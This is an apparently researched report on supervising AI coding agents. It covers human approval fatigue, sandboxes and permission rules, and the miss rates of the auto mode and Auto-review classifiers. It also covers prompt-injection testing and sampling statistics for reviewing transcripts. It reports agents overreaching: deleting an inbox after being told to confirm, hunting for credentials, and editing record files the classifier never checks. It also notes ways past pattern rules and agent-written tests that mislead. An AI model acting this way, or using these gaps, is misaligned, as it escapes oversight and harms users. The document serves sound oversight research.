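The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts rather than dozens, knew the day's goals, did not have to read code, and judged unwanted favours rather than destructive commands. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is large enough to suggest that people can judge actions one at a time when there are few prompts and each describes a consequence they understand.

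Yan's other two groups had fewer prompts and did no better. In one, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and passed 10 to the participant, including all seven that overreached and should have been refused. Participants still approved the overreaching actions 46% of the time.

In the other group, participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put the decision off until the action came up, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach overall. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so an operator can't judge oversight by asking overseers whether they feel in control. The groups were small, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, so the ranking of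 the three designs is less certain than the finding that people approve a lot of overreach.

### Why attention fades

Researchers studied this problem in other automated systems long before AI agents. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue is when people pay less attention because they have to approve many requests. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer sees 100 a day, a dangerous one appears about every ten working days. On the other days, reading the prompts carefully takes time and finds nothing, so people learn to stop reading them carefully.

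A slower problem is that operators lose skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, and so is less prepared to step in when the machine fails. The failures left to the operator also tend to be rare and difficult.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has two jobs, getting the task done and supervising how the agent does it, and the first encourages fast approval. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Because the user does less of the underlying work, they slowly lose the knowledge needed to judge it.

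Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human approval, so if tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. This would make careful review even less likely. They present this as a risk, not as something observed in a deployed agent.

The evidence for fatigue is better than the evidence for lost skill. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is what we would expect from approval fatigue, subject to the doubt about fast clickers. For lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on self-reports and on studies of other tasks, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It seems plausible that supervising agents for years has a similar effect, but a single coding session is too short to test that.

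Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns information for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Their argument is only partly convincing, because Anthropic's usage data show that experienced users do adapt, though they do so by approving fewer actions individually.

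### Remedies, and whether they work

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, which fall into a few families:

- **Friction:** the reviewer writes down their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, or answers a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Fewer and larger decisions:** the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it as one batch, and software handles the checks that need no judgement.
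- **Measuring the reviewer:** the organisation tracks whether review times fall, or plants known errors, called canaries, to see whether the reviewer catches them.
- **Staffing:** reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks, regularly do the work without AI, and do not personally benefit from an approval.

Most of these come from research on other kinds of automation, and some are new proposals. The paper argues for using them but doesn't test them on people who supervise agents. Friction has some experimental support from studies of AI-assisted decisions, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike the systems that make them rely less on AI. Friction also only makes sense once there are fewer prompts, because nobody will write down an independent opinion 100 times a day.

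Canaries look the most practical, and Anthropic's experiment was in effect a canary test with one planted command per person. An organisation needs only a few per reviewer to detect a serious problem. Someone who catches 90% of dangerous commands would miss three in a row 0.1% of the time, while someone who catches 13.6% would miss all three 64% of the time. Canaries can reveal that a reviewer has stopped reading, but they don't make the reviewer start again. Mitchell and colleagues add that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job.

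### How developers supervise agents in practice

Experienced developers have mostly moved their attention away from individual actions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in mid-2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent and reviewed the results afterwards. They rarely watched the agent work, partly because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly.

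When reviewing results, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier.

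Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and it is hard to see how anyone could supervise a fast agent without some of them. But each depends on an assumption that can fail. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that when an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. Codex CLI's misleading test results in Dhuri's study are an example. The fourth shortcut is the most worrying, because developers rely on the agent most where they are least able to notice its mistakes. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at one large technology company, so other workplaces may differ.

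Usage data show the same shift on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

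The reasons for the interruptions make them look less like a safety measure. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The data therefore show that people are still steering, but not that they would notice a dangerous command in time. Some actions also finish before anyone can react. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

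Reviewing work after it is done is also getting harder to keep up with. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer's monthly output had risen from 21 to 44 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), and the company-wide total had more than tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

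The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of close attention to give, so the extra changes got little scrutiny.

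This did not obviously harm the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. Much of the old reviewing may have caught little, or these measures may miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands or security holes that nobody has found yet. The evidence rules out only a sudden drop in quality, and it comes from a single company with generous AI budgets.

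### Which approvals still earn their cost?

An approval prompt is worth showing if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the time it takes. The likely benefit depends on how often such an action is harmful, how bad the harm would be, and how often the person would catch it. A person catches fewer harmful actions when they have more prompts to answer, so every unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less useful.

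This favours requiring approval only for a short list of actions that are hard to undo. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. For an agent that makes 500 tool calls a day, that is about four. Yan's participants took 8 seconds per action, and at that rate approving all 500 would take over an hour. Reviewing only the four would take four minutes, even at a minute each. The 0.8% is a rough guide, because a model estimated it from single tool calls and the share will be higher in some settings, such as a payments department.

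The wording of these prompts also matters, because a reviewer can judge "Delete 9,100 MB that another team used this morning" but not the name of a script. Salerno and colleagues recommend making clear whether an action can be reversed, and separating what the agent is technically allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. People approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had correctly passed to them, so a prompt should probably also include the reason it appeared, for example that the user never asked for a purchase.

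Plans are worth approving because the approval often changes the work and comes before the agent has done anything. This fits the proposal by Wang and colleagues that agents should hand control to people at meaningful decision points, such as a choice between approaches, and handle the low-level steps themselves. The approval covers only the plan, so a person or a system still has to check that the agent follows it.

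Allow-rules deserve more care than any single prompt, because one click can permit thousands of later actions. Approving a rule is close to reviewing a script, and a manager can read an organisation's whole list of rules in a few minutes. A rule that lets the agent run one named code formatter is easy to judge, but if a rule lets it run any Python program, those programs run without review.

The case for human approval is weak for routine, reversible steps inside a project folder. People refuse few of these requests, and answering them uses up attention they need for the four irreversible actions among the 500. If people don't review every action, something else has to pick out those four, and current products increasingly use an automated check to do this.

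## How do automated checks decide what an agent may do?

Suppose a company tells an agent to free up disk space on a server. The company can check the agent's work without a person in four ways:

- A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and privileges the agent can use at all.
- A fixed rule refuses any command that matches a pattern, such as one that deletes a whole folder.
- An output test looks at the result, for example by checking that the company's website still loads.
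- A model classifier, which is a second language model, reads each command and judges whether the company authorised it.

Sandboxes and fixed rules set hard limits on what an agent can do. An agent with no access to the customer database can't delete it, whatever its goal and however often it tries. A classifier only makes the deletion less likely. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time.

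### Sandboxes and permission limits

The operating system enforces a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that its coding agent Codex can typically touch only the current project on a user's own computer and has no network access by default. A developer therefore doesn't have to understand a command to know that it can't upload anything.

These limits also stop agents from doing some legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then with strict ones. The strict restrictions allowed connections only to listed network addresses, made most of the file system read-only, removed administrator rights, and applied to every program the agent started. All 12 agents solved fewer tasks and cost more per task. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok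 4.5's fell by only 7.1 points, but it cost 167% more to run. Seven of the 89 tasks had no solution that complied with the limits, which accounts for up to 7.9 points of each agent's loss.

A sandbox can't distinguish good actions from bad ones inside its boundary. An agent allowed to edit a project folder can also ruin every file in it. The protection it gives also depends on the operator drawing the boundary in the right place and on the sandbox software having no flaws.

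### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares a tool call with a pattern and gives the same result every time. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks matching actions in every mode, including the one that switches off all approval prompts. OpenAI uses similar rules for network access when its own staff run Codex. Codex may contact expected addresses, can't contact prohibited ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, recommends sorting actions by risk and reversibility. Some actions go ahead automatically, some go ahead while the software notifies an operator, and others wait for a person to approve them. A gateway between the agent and its tools then enforces these categories.

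A rule that checks commands against a text pattern applies only to commands that match the pattern. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring human approval for commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, doesn't apply if the agent puts an extra option between "git" and "push".

Many sensible instructions can't be written as permission patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in plain English. A classifier labelled 16.6% of them as enforceable by the product's built-in permission controls, but only about 35% of those labels were correct, so the true share is probably well under 10%. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns don't inspect.

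### Tests of the finished work

Output tests range from ordinary software tests to reviews of finished code by a language model. OpenAI found that GPT-5, as a reviewer, caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run the code.

Work that passes a test may still have faults the test doesn't check for, and the test itself may be wrong. On one of the tasks that Davidovich and colleagues used, the original test failed every attempt made under the strict limits because it demanded details that the task didn't require. After the researchers corrected the test, 80.6% of attempts passed. An output test also runs too late to stop an agent from sending an email or deleting a database. A company that wants to prevent such actions, but can't describe them in a fixed rule, needs something that can judge what an action means before the agent takes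 it.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is the automated check that caught far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 paid testers did. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user wanted, make an honest mistake about what an action affects, follow instructions an attacker planted in something it read, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. In one example, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials instead of asking.

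Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Read-only actions and commands covered by a narrow allow-rule go ahead, as they do with permission prompts. Claude Code suspends very broad allow-rules, such as one for any Python program, while auto mode is on.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can normally undo them with version control, which keeps earlier copies.
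3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds an exception to the second tier. Edits to certain protected files, such as most of Claude Code's own configuration, go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to "err on the side of blocking", gives a one-word answer. The action runs if the filter clears it; otherwise, the model gets the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision. Most actions need only the fast filter, so the slower reasoning adds little computation overall.

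In Anthropic's tests, the reasoning stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. More than half of the final misses were therefore dangerous actions that the fast filter had flagged but the reasoning stage then allowed. Anthropic accepted these extra misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

The classifier applies block rules written in plain English. It launched with more than 20, covering actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust something the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass review and affect other people. Anthropic has since added about 30 more, such as rules against merging code that no human has approved and against disabling a test that guards a security feature.

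Users can override most block rules, but only by describing the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but "force-push this branch" does. A few rules, called hard denies, apply even if the user asks for the action. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to outsiders. A hard deny is weaker than a fixed deny rule because it works only if a model correctly classifies the action, so Anthropic tells administrators to use fixed deny rules for anything that must never run.

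### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the run continues and the agent is notified of the block. Its instructions are to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

This safeguard works only when a user is there to answer. In the March 2026 version, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached the limit on repeated blocks. According to later documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. Users can therefore no longer rely on repeated blocks to stop an unattended run.

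An agent may also delegate work to other agents, called subagents. The classifier checks the task before a subagent starts, each action during the work, and the whole history at the end. If it finds a problem at the end, it only warns the agent that delegated the work, since the actions have already happened.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results of those calls.

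Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that they can't cause the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes tool results because files and web pages may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content. Anthropic also tried including both the messages and the results, and the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, the classifier had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

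The drawback is that the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. If an agent looks up a list of jobs and then cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't see whose job that was. Anthropic has since filled in some of these gaps. For example, Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also blocks the forced deletion of a folder if the folder's name isn't in the command and appeared only in earlier results. The agent can try again with the full name written out.

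### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that acts only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, for example to reach a blocked network address or edit a file outside the permitted folders. Anything the sandbox allows goes ahead without review.

The reviewer is a separate Codex agent. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it reads the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up, but rarely does. It can therefore more easily find out whose job "abc123" is, but it is also more exposed to persuasion and planted instructions. The two companies tested on different actions, so their published error rates can't show which choice is better.

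Codex stops a turn after the reviewer refuses three times in a row, or in ten of the turn's last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one more attempt, but the reviewer judges it again and may still refuse.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found another way forward in 4 of those 7 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3, so people answered 3 requests instead of 720.

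The snapshot shows how much the reviewer reduces interruptions, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. On artificial test cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, but this is a weak test of accuracy because users approve nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues say they don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

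### How often is a block justified?

The 0.4% false-alarm rate for auto mode comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees in tests published in March 2026. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real overeager actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

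The 17% may also be optimistic. Each of the 52 actions had been refused by an employee or flagged later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the fast filter.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to a force-push, and approval of one action doesn't extend to later, similar ones. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

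Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than correct blocks, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier stops about 17 of them and lets 3 through. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,980 harmless actions, or about 40. Only about 29% of its blocks are therefore justified. The share depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are:

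| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Stopped | Let through | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 40 | 4% |
| 20 | 16.6 | 3.4 | 40 | 29% |
| 200 | 166 | 34 | 39 | 81% |

If 20 of every 10,000 actions were harmful, the fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless ones, and only 2% of its blocks would be justified. Reducing these mistaken blocks is the main reason to add the reasoning stage, even though more harmful actions then get through.

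The classifier can be worth using even if only a small share of its blocks are justified, because a false alarm usually just makes the agent retry once, while a correct block can prevent serious damage. At Anthropic, for example, the classifier stopped an agent from killing processes across roughly 2,000 containers, which would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

The number of blocks is weak evidence of how much harm a check prevents. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if a typical session sends 26 harmless actions to the classifier, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would by itself produce at least one block in about 10% of sessions. Gusto would have to look at the blocked actions to know how many were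 dangerous.

### Why an independent test found 81% misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April with requests that left the exact target unclear. They gave the agent 128 tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files, in simulated systems where the user's items sat next to similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 would have affected at least one forbidden item, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, or 81%.

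Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from actions that the classifier never checked. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored item, it often edited the record file instead, and auto mode allows such edits without review. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Anthropic's assumption that users can undo project edits is reasonable for source code, but less so for a file that controls a live system.

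The classifier missed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions that reached it (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 harmless ones (32%). Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose cases close to the line between permitted and forbidden. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and had already attracted someone's attention, so they were probably easier to recognise.

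The check made little difference overall. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with all checks switched off and 32.8% with auto mode on.

### Bad judgement or missing instructions?

Some of these misses may have more to do with the requests than with the classifier. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three checks missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, respectively. They blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones, so there was no clear evidence that they could distinguish the two.

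The researchers then looked at why each of the 143 actions counted as forbidden. Of these, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The agent tried to delete someone else's file, and the check approved it.

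When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, the checks did much better on the same 132 actions. False alarms fell too:

| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

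The requests were only part of the problem. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Its launch article gives the example of an agent that guesses which job a user wants to cancel, which auto mode is meant to block. By that standard, the classifier was wrong to approve deleting another person's file. But a classifier that applied the standard strictly would also block many deletions the user did want, because an unclear request authorises no particular file. It would often be sensible to ask the user.

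Replacing the checking model with a more capable one from the same company didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the reasoning stage, which the product counts as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

The checker missed less when it could see the results of tool calls, but only if the request stated the limits clearly. Across ten model settings, seeing the results cut misses from 9% to 2% when the limits were clear, but made no improvement under the original requests (58% missed without the results, 62% with them). For example, a checker can't easily apply a rule that the agent may cancel only Alex's jobs if it can't see which jobs are Alex's. Anthropic withholds tool results from its checker to protect it against planted instructions,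 and this makes some clear rules harder to enforce.

The checks also varied from run to run, like the agents they supervise. When Claude Code's check was run three times on the same 24 forbidden actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Approvals from such a check are less repeatable than those from a fixed rule.

Stating the limits clearly helped the agents even more than the checks did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of them attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. But the researchers took these limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A user might leave some out, for example because they have forgotten that colleagues keep files in the same folder.

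Companies can write down the limits they already know. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, engineers use fixed rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletion, and leave the rest to the classifier. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman at Gusto turns auto mode off when working on production systems and checks each tool call by hand.

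### Results against deliberate attacks

Anthropic also hired the safety company Apollo Research to test auto mode against artificial attacks, and Apollo found some that the classifier missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks new to Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. This suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared. The 7% doesn't replace the 17% from March, because the two rates come from different kinds of action.

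A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which planted instructions were meant to take over an agent. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with auto mode off. Since the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the check, these results reveal little about how much it helps. The effect of a check is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

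### Does auto mode reduce harm in real use?

The best evidence from real use is still Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The sessions came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Manual sessions had higher rates of unrequested harm at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

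However, Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode, and a difference in those shares could reverse the result. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 63 contained serious harm, the rate among flagged sessions would be 6.3%. If they flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions and 72 contained serious harm, the rate would be 2.4%, even though auto mode had more sessions with serious harm. These counts are invented, but they are consistent with the published percentages.

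Users' choice of mode could also distort the comparison. Kunsman, for example, switches to manual approval for production systems, where a mistake can do serious damage. Anthropic could remove this problem by assigning modes at random. It could remove the problem with flagging by grading a random sample of all sessions, including those its safety systems never flagged.

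## How many runs must a person read, and which ones?

Automated checks let some harmful actions through, and a company can only find out how many by having people read finished runs, though they can rarely read every one. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) describes 6,390 transcripts from agents attempting cybersecurity tasks at AISI. Many were over 10,000 words long. Reading 10,000 words takes 40 minutes at 250 words a minute, so one person working full time would need about two years to read 6,390 transcripts of that length.

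Companies can use sampled review, in which people read some runs and draw conclusions about the rest. A sample can show that an agent fails in about 4% of runs, give or take a couple of percentage points, but not that it never fails, because a failure may be in a run that nobody read.

If people read n randomly chosen runs and find failures in a share p of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 failures in 500 runs, the estimate is 4% and the margin is 1.7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 2.3% and 5.7%. To halve the margin, people must read four times as many runs.

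The total number of runs hardly affects the margin of error unless people read a large share of them. A random sample of 500 runs from 10,000 gives almost the same margin as 500 from 10 million. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. Silence from 99% of residents is better evidence than silence from 10%, but neither proves that there were no burglaries.

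### What a clean sample can show

The margin formula doesn't work when people find no failures, because p = 0 gives a margin of zero. We can instead calculate the chance of seeing at least one failure. If an agent fails in a share p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing a failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is the formula for pass@k, applied to failures. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, someone who reads 300 runs has only a 26% chance of seeing one.

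If each run independently has a probability p of failing, a person who reads n runs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, n is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

The same calculation gives the rule of three, which statisticians usually credit to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If n random runs contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 clean runs put the rate below about 1%. "95% confidence" means that an agent that fails in 1% or more of its runs would produce 300 clean runs at most 5% of the time.

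All this assumes that the reader notices every failure. If the reader notices only a share s of them, p becomes p × s in the formula, and a reader who notices half needs about twice as many runs:

| True failure rate | Runs to read, reader notices every failure | Reading time at 40 minutes each | Runs to read, reader notices half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 1 week | 119 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 weeks | 598 |
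| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 year | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 years | 59,914 |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used this kind of calculation to plan a search for faulty tests. They assumed that human readers catch 80% of faults and automated scanners catch 50%. To rule out a fault rate of 5% or more, people would have to read about 75 transcripts and find no faults, or a scanner would have to scan about 120 and find none.

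When a medical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A company that reports "no failures found" should likewise say how many runs people read and what share of failures those readers can catch.

Reading a small sample is still a very good way to find common faults. *AgentDrift* (2026) describes a collection of agent transcripts, labelled step by step, in which some agents follow instructions that an attacker planted. When the researchers inspected a first draft, they found that fewer than one in ten of the labels for attacked runs were correct, so they rewrote the labelling rules. Reading even five of those labels would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

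Comparing two versions of an agent takes much more reading than finding a common fault. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester needs about 3,679 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Most companies that announce a safer version after reading a few hundred runs therefore can't know from those runs that it is safer.

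### Should one failure be enough to reject an agent?

Manufacturers use this kind of arithmetic in acceptance sampling, when testing every item would take too long, cost too much or destroy the goods. An inspector tests a random sample from a batch of, say, fuses, and accepts or rejects the whole batch according to how many in the sample are defective. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the method in the 1920s, and it became common during the Second World War. The US military published standard tables for it, known as MIL-STD-105, which many civilian firms also adopted.

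An acceptance plan sets the sample size and the largest number of defects that the inspector will accept. A company could use such a plan to decide whether a new version of an agent may go into service. Each plan below gives an agent that fails in 1% of runs only a 5% chance of passing, but the plans treat a better agent very differently:

| Runs to read | Failures allowed | Chance that an agent with a 0.2% failure rate passes |
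|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% |
| 773 | 3 | 93% |

A rule that allows no failures needs the least reading, but it rejects nearly half of the agents whose failure rate is one fifth of the limit. A developer whose good agent is rejected may repeat the test until it passes, but an agent with a 1% failure rate would also pass eventually if retested the same way. Larger plans require more reading but are less likely to reject a good agent by chance.

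*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) required each robot skill to complete at least 95 of 100 trials, with no safety aborts in any of the 100. Twelve candidates completed enough trials, but five of them failed because of one to four aborts. The researchers retested the four skills nearest the limit on 300 new layouts and judged that one had probably failed through bad luck. The test could also pass a skill that aborts in 1% of trials but happened not to in these 100.

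A factory can keep a rejected batch of fuses in the warehouse, but by the time an agent finishes a live run, it has already sent the emails and issued the refunds. Acceptance sampling can prevent harm if a company applies it to test runs before release, but with live runs the company can only use it to decide whether the agent may continue.

### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

In simple random selection, every run has the same chance of being in the sample. This is easy to do and gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but the sample may include very few runs from a small, dangerous group. Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 runs involve payments. A random sample of 500 runs will include only about 25 of them. If 10% of those fail, the margin of error is about 12 points, too wide for the estimate to be of much use.

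In stratified selection, the company divides the runs into groups and then draws a random sample from each. If it reads 250 payment runs and 250 others, the margin for payments shrinks to under 4 points. To estimate the overall failure rate, it then has to weight each group's rate by the group's share of all runs. Suppose people find 25 failures among the payment runs and 1 among the others. The overall failure rate is 5% × 10% + 95% × 0.4%, or about 0.9%. Without the weights, the company would divide 26 by 500 and get 5.2%, which is nearly six times too high.

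*AgentDrift* describes a final check in which researchers read 200 transcripts in full from each of six categories, so the smaller categories got as much attention as the larger ones.

In risk-based selection, people read the runs that look most worrying, such as those in which the agent deleted something or repeatedly hit an access error. They find more failures per hour this way, which helps if the aim is to fix problems. But they can infer little about the other runs from the failure rate among these, and runs that fail in an unexpected way may not look worrying.

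A company can keep much of the benefit of risk-based selection and still estimate the overall failure rate. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give every run a known, nonzero chance of human review. Suppose people read every run that deletes data and a random 1 in 50 of the rest. A failure in a deletion run then counts once, while a failure in any other run counts 50 times, because about 49 similar failures probably went unread. The estimate becomes unreliable if reviewers skip dull transcripts or swap them for more interesting ones, because nobody then knows the true chance of selection.

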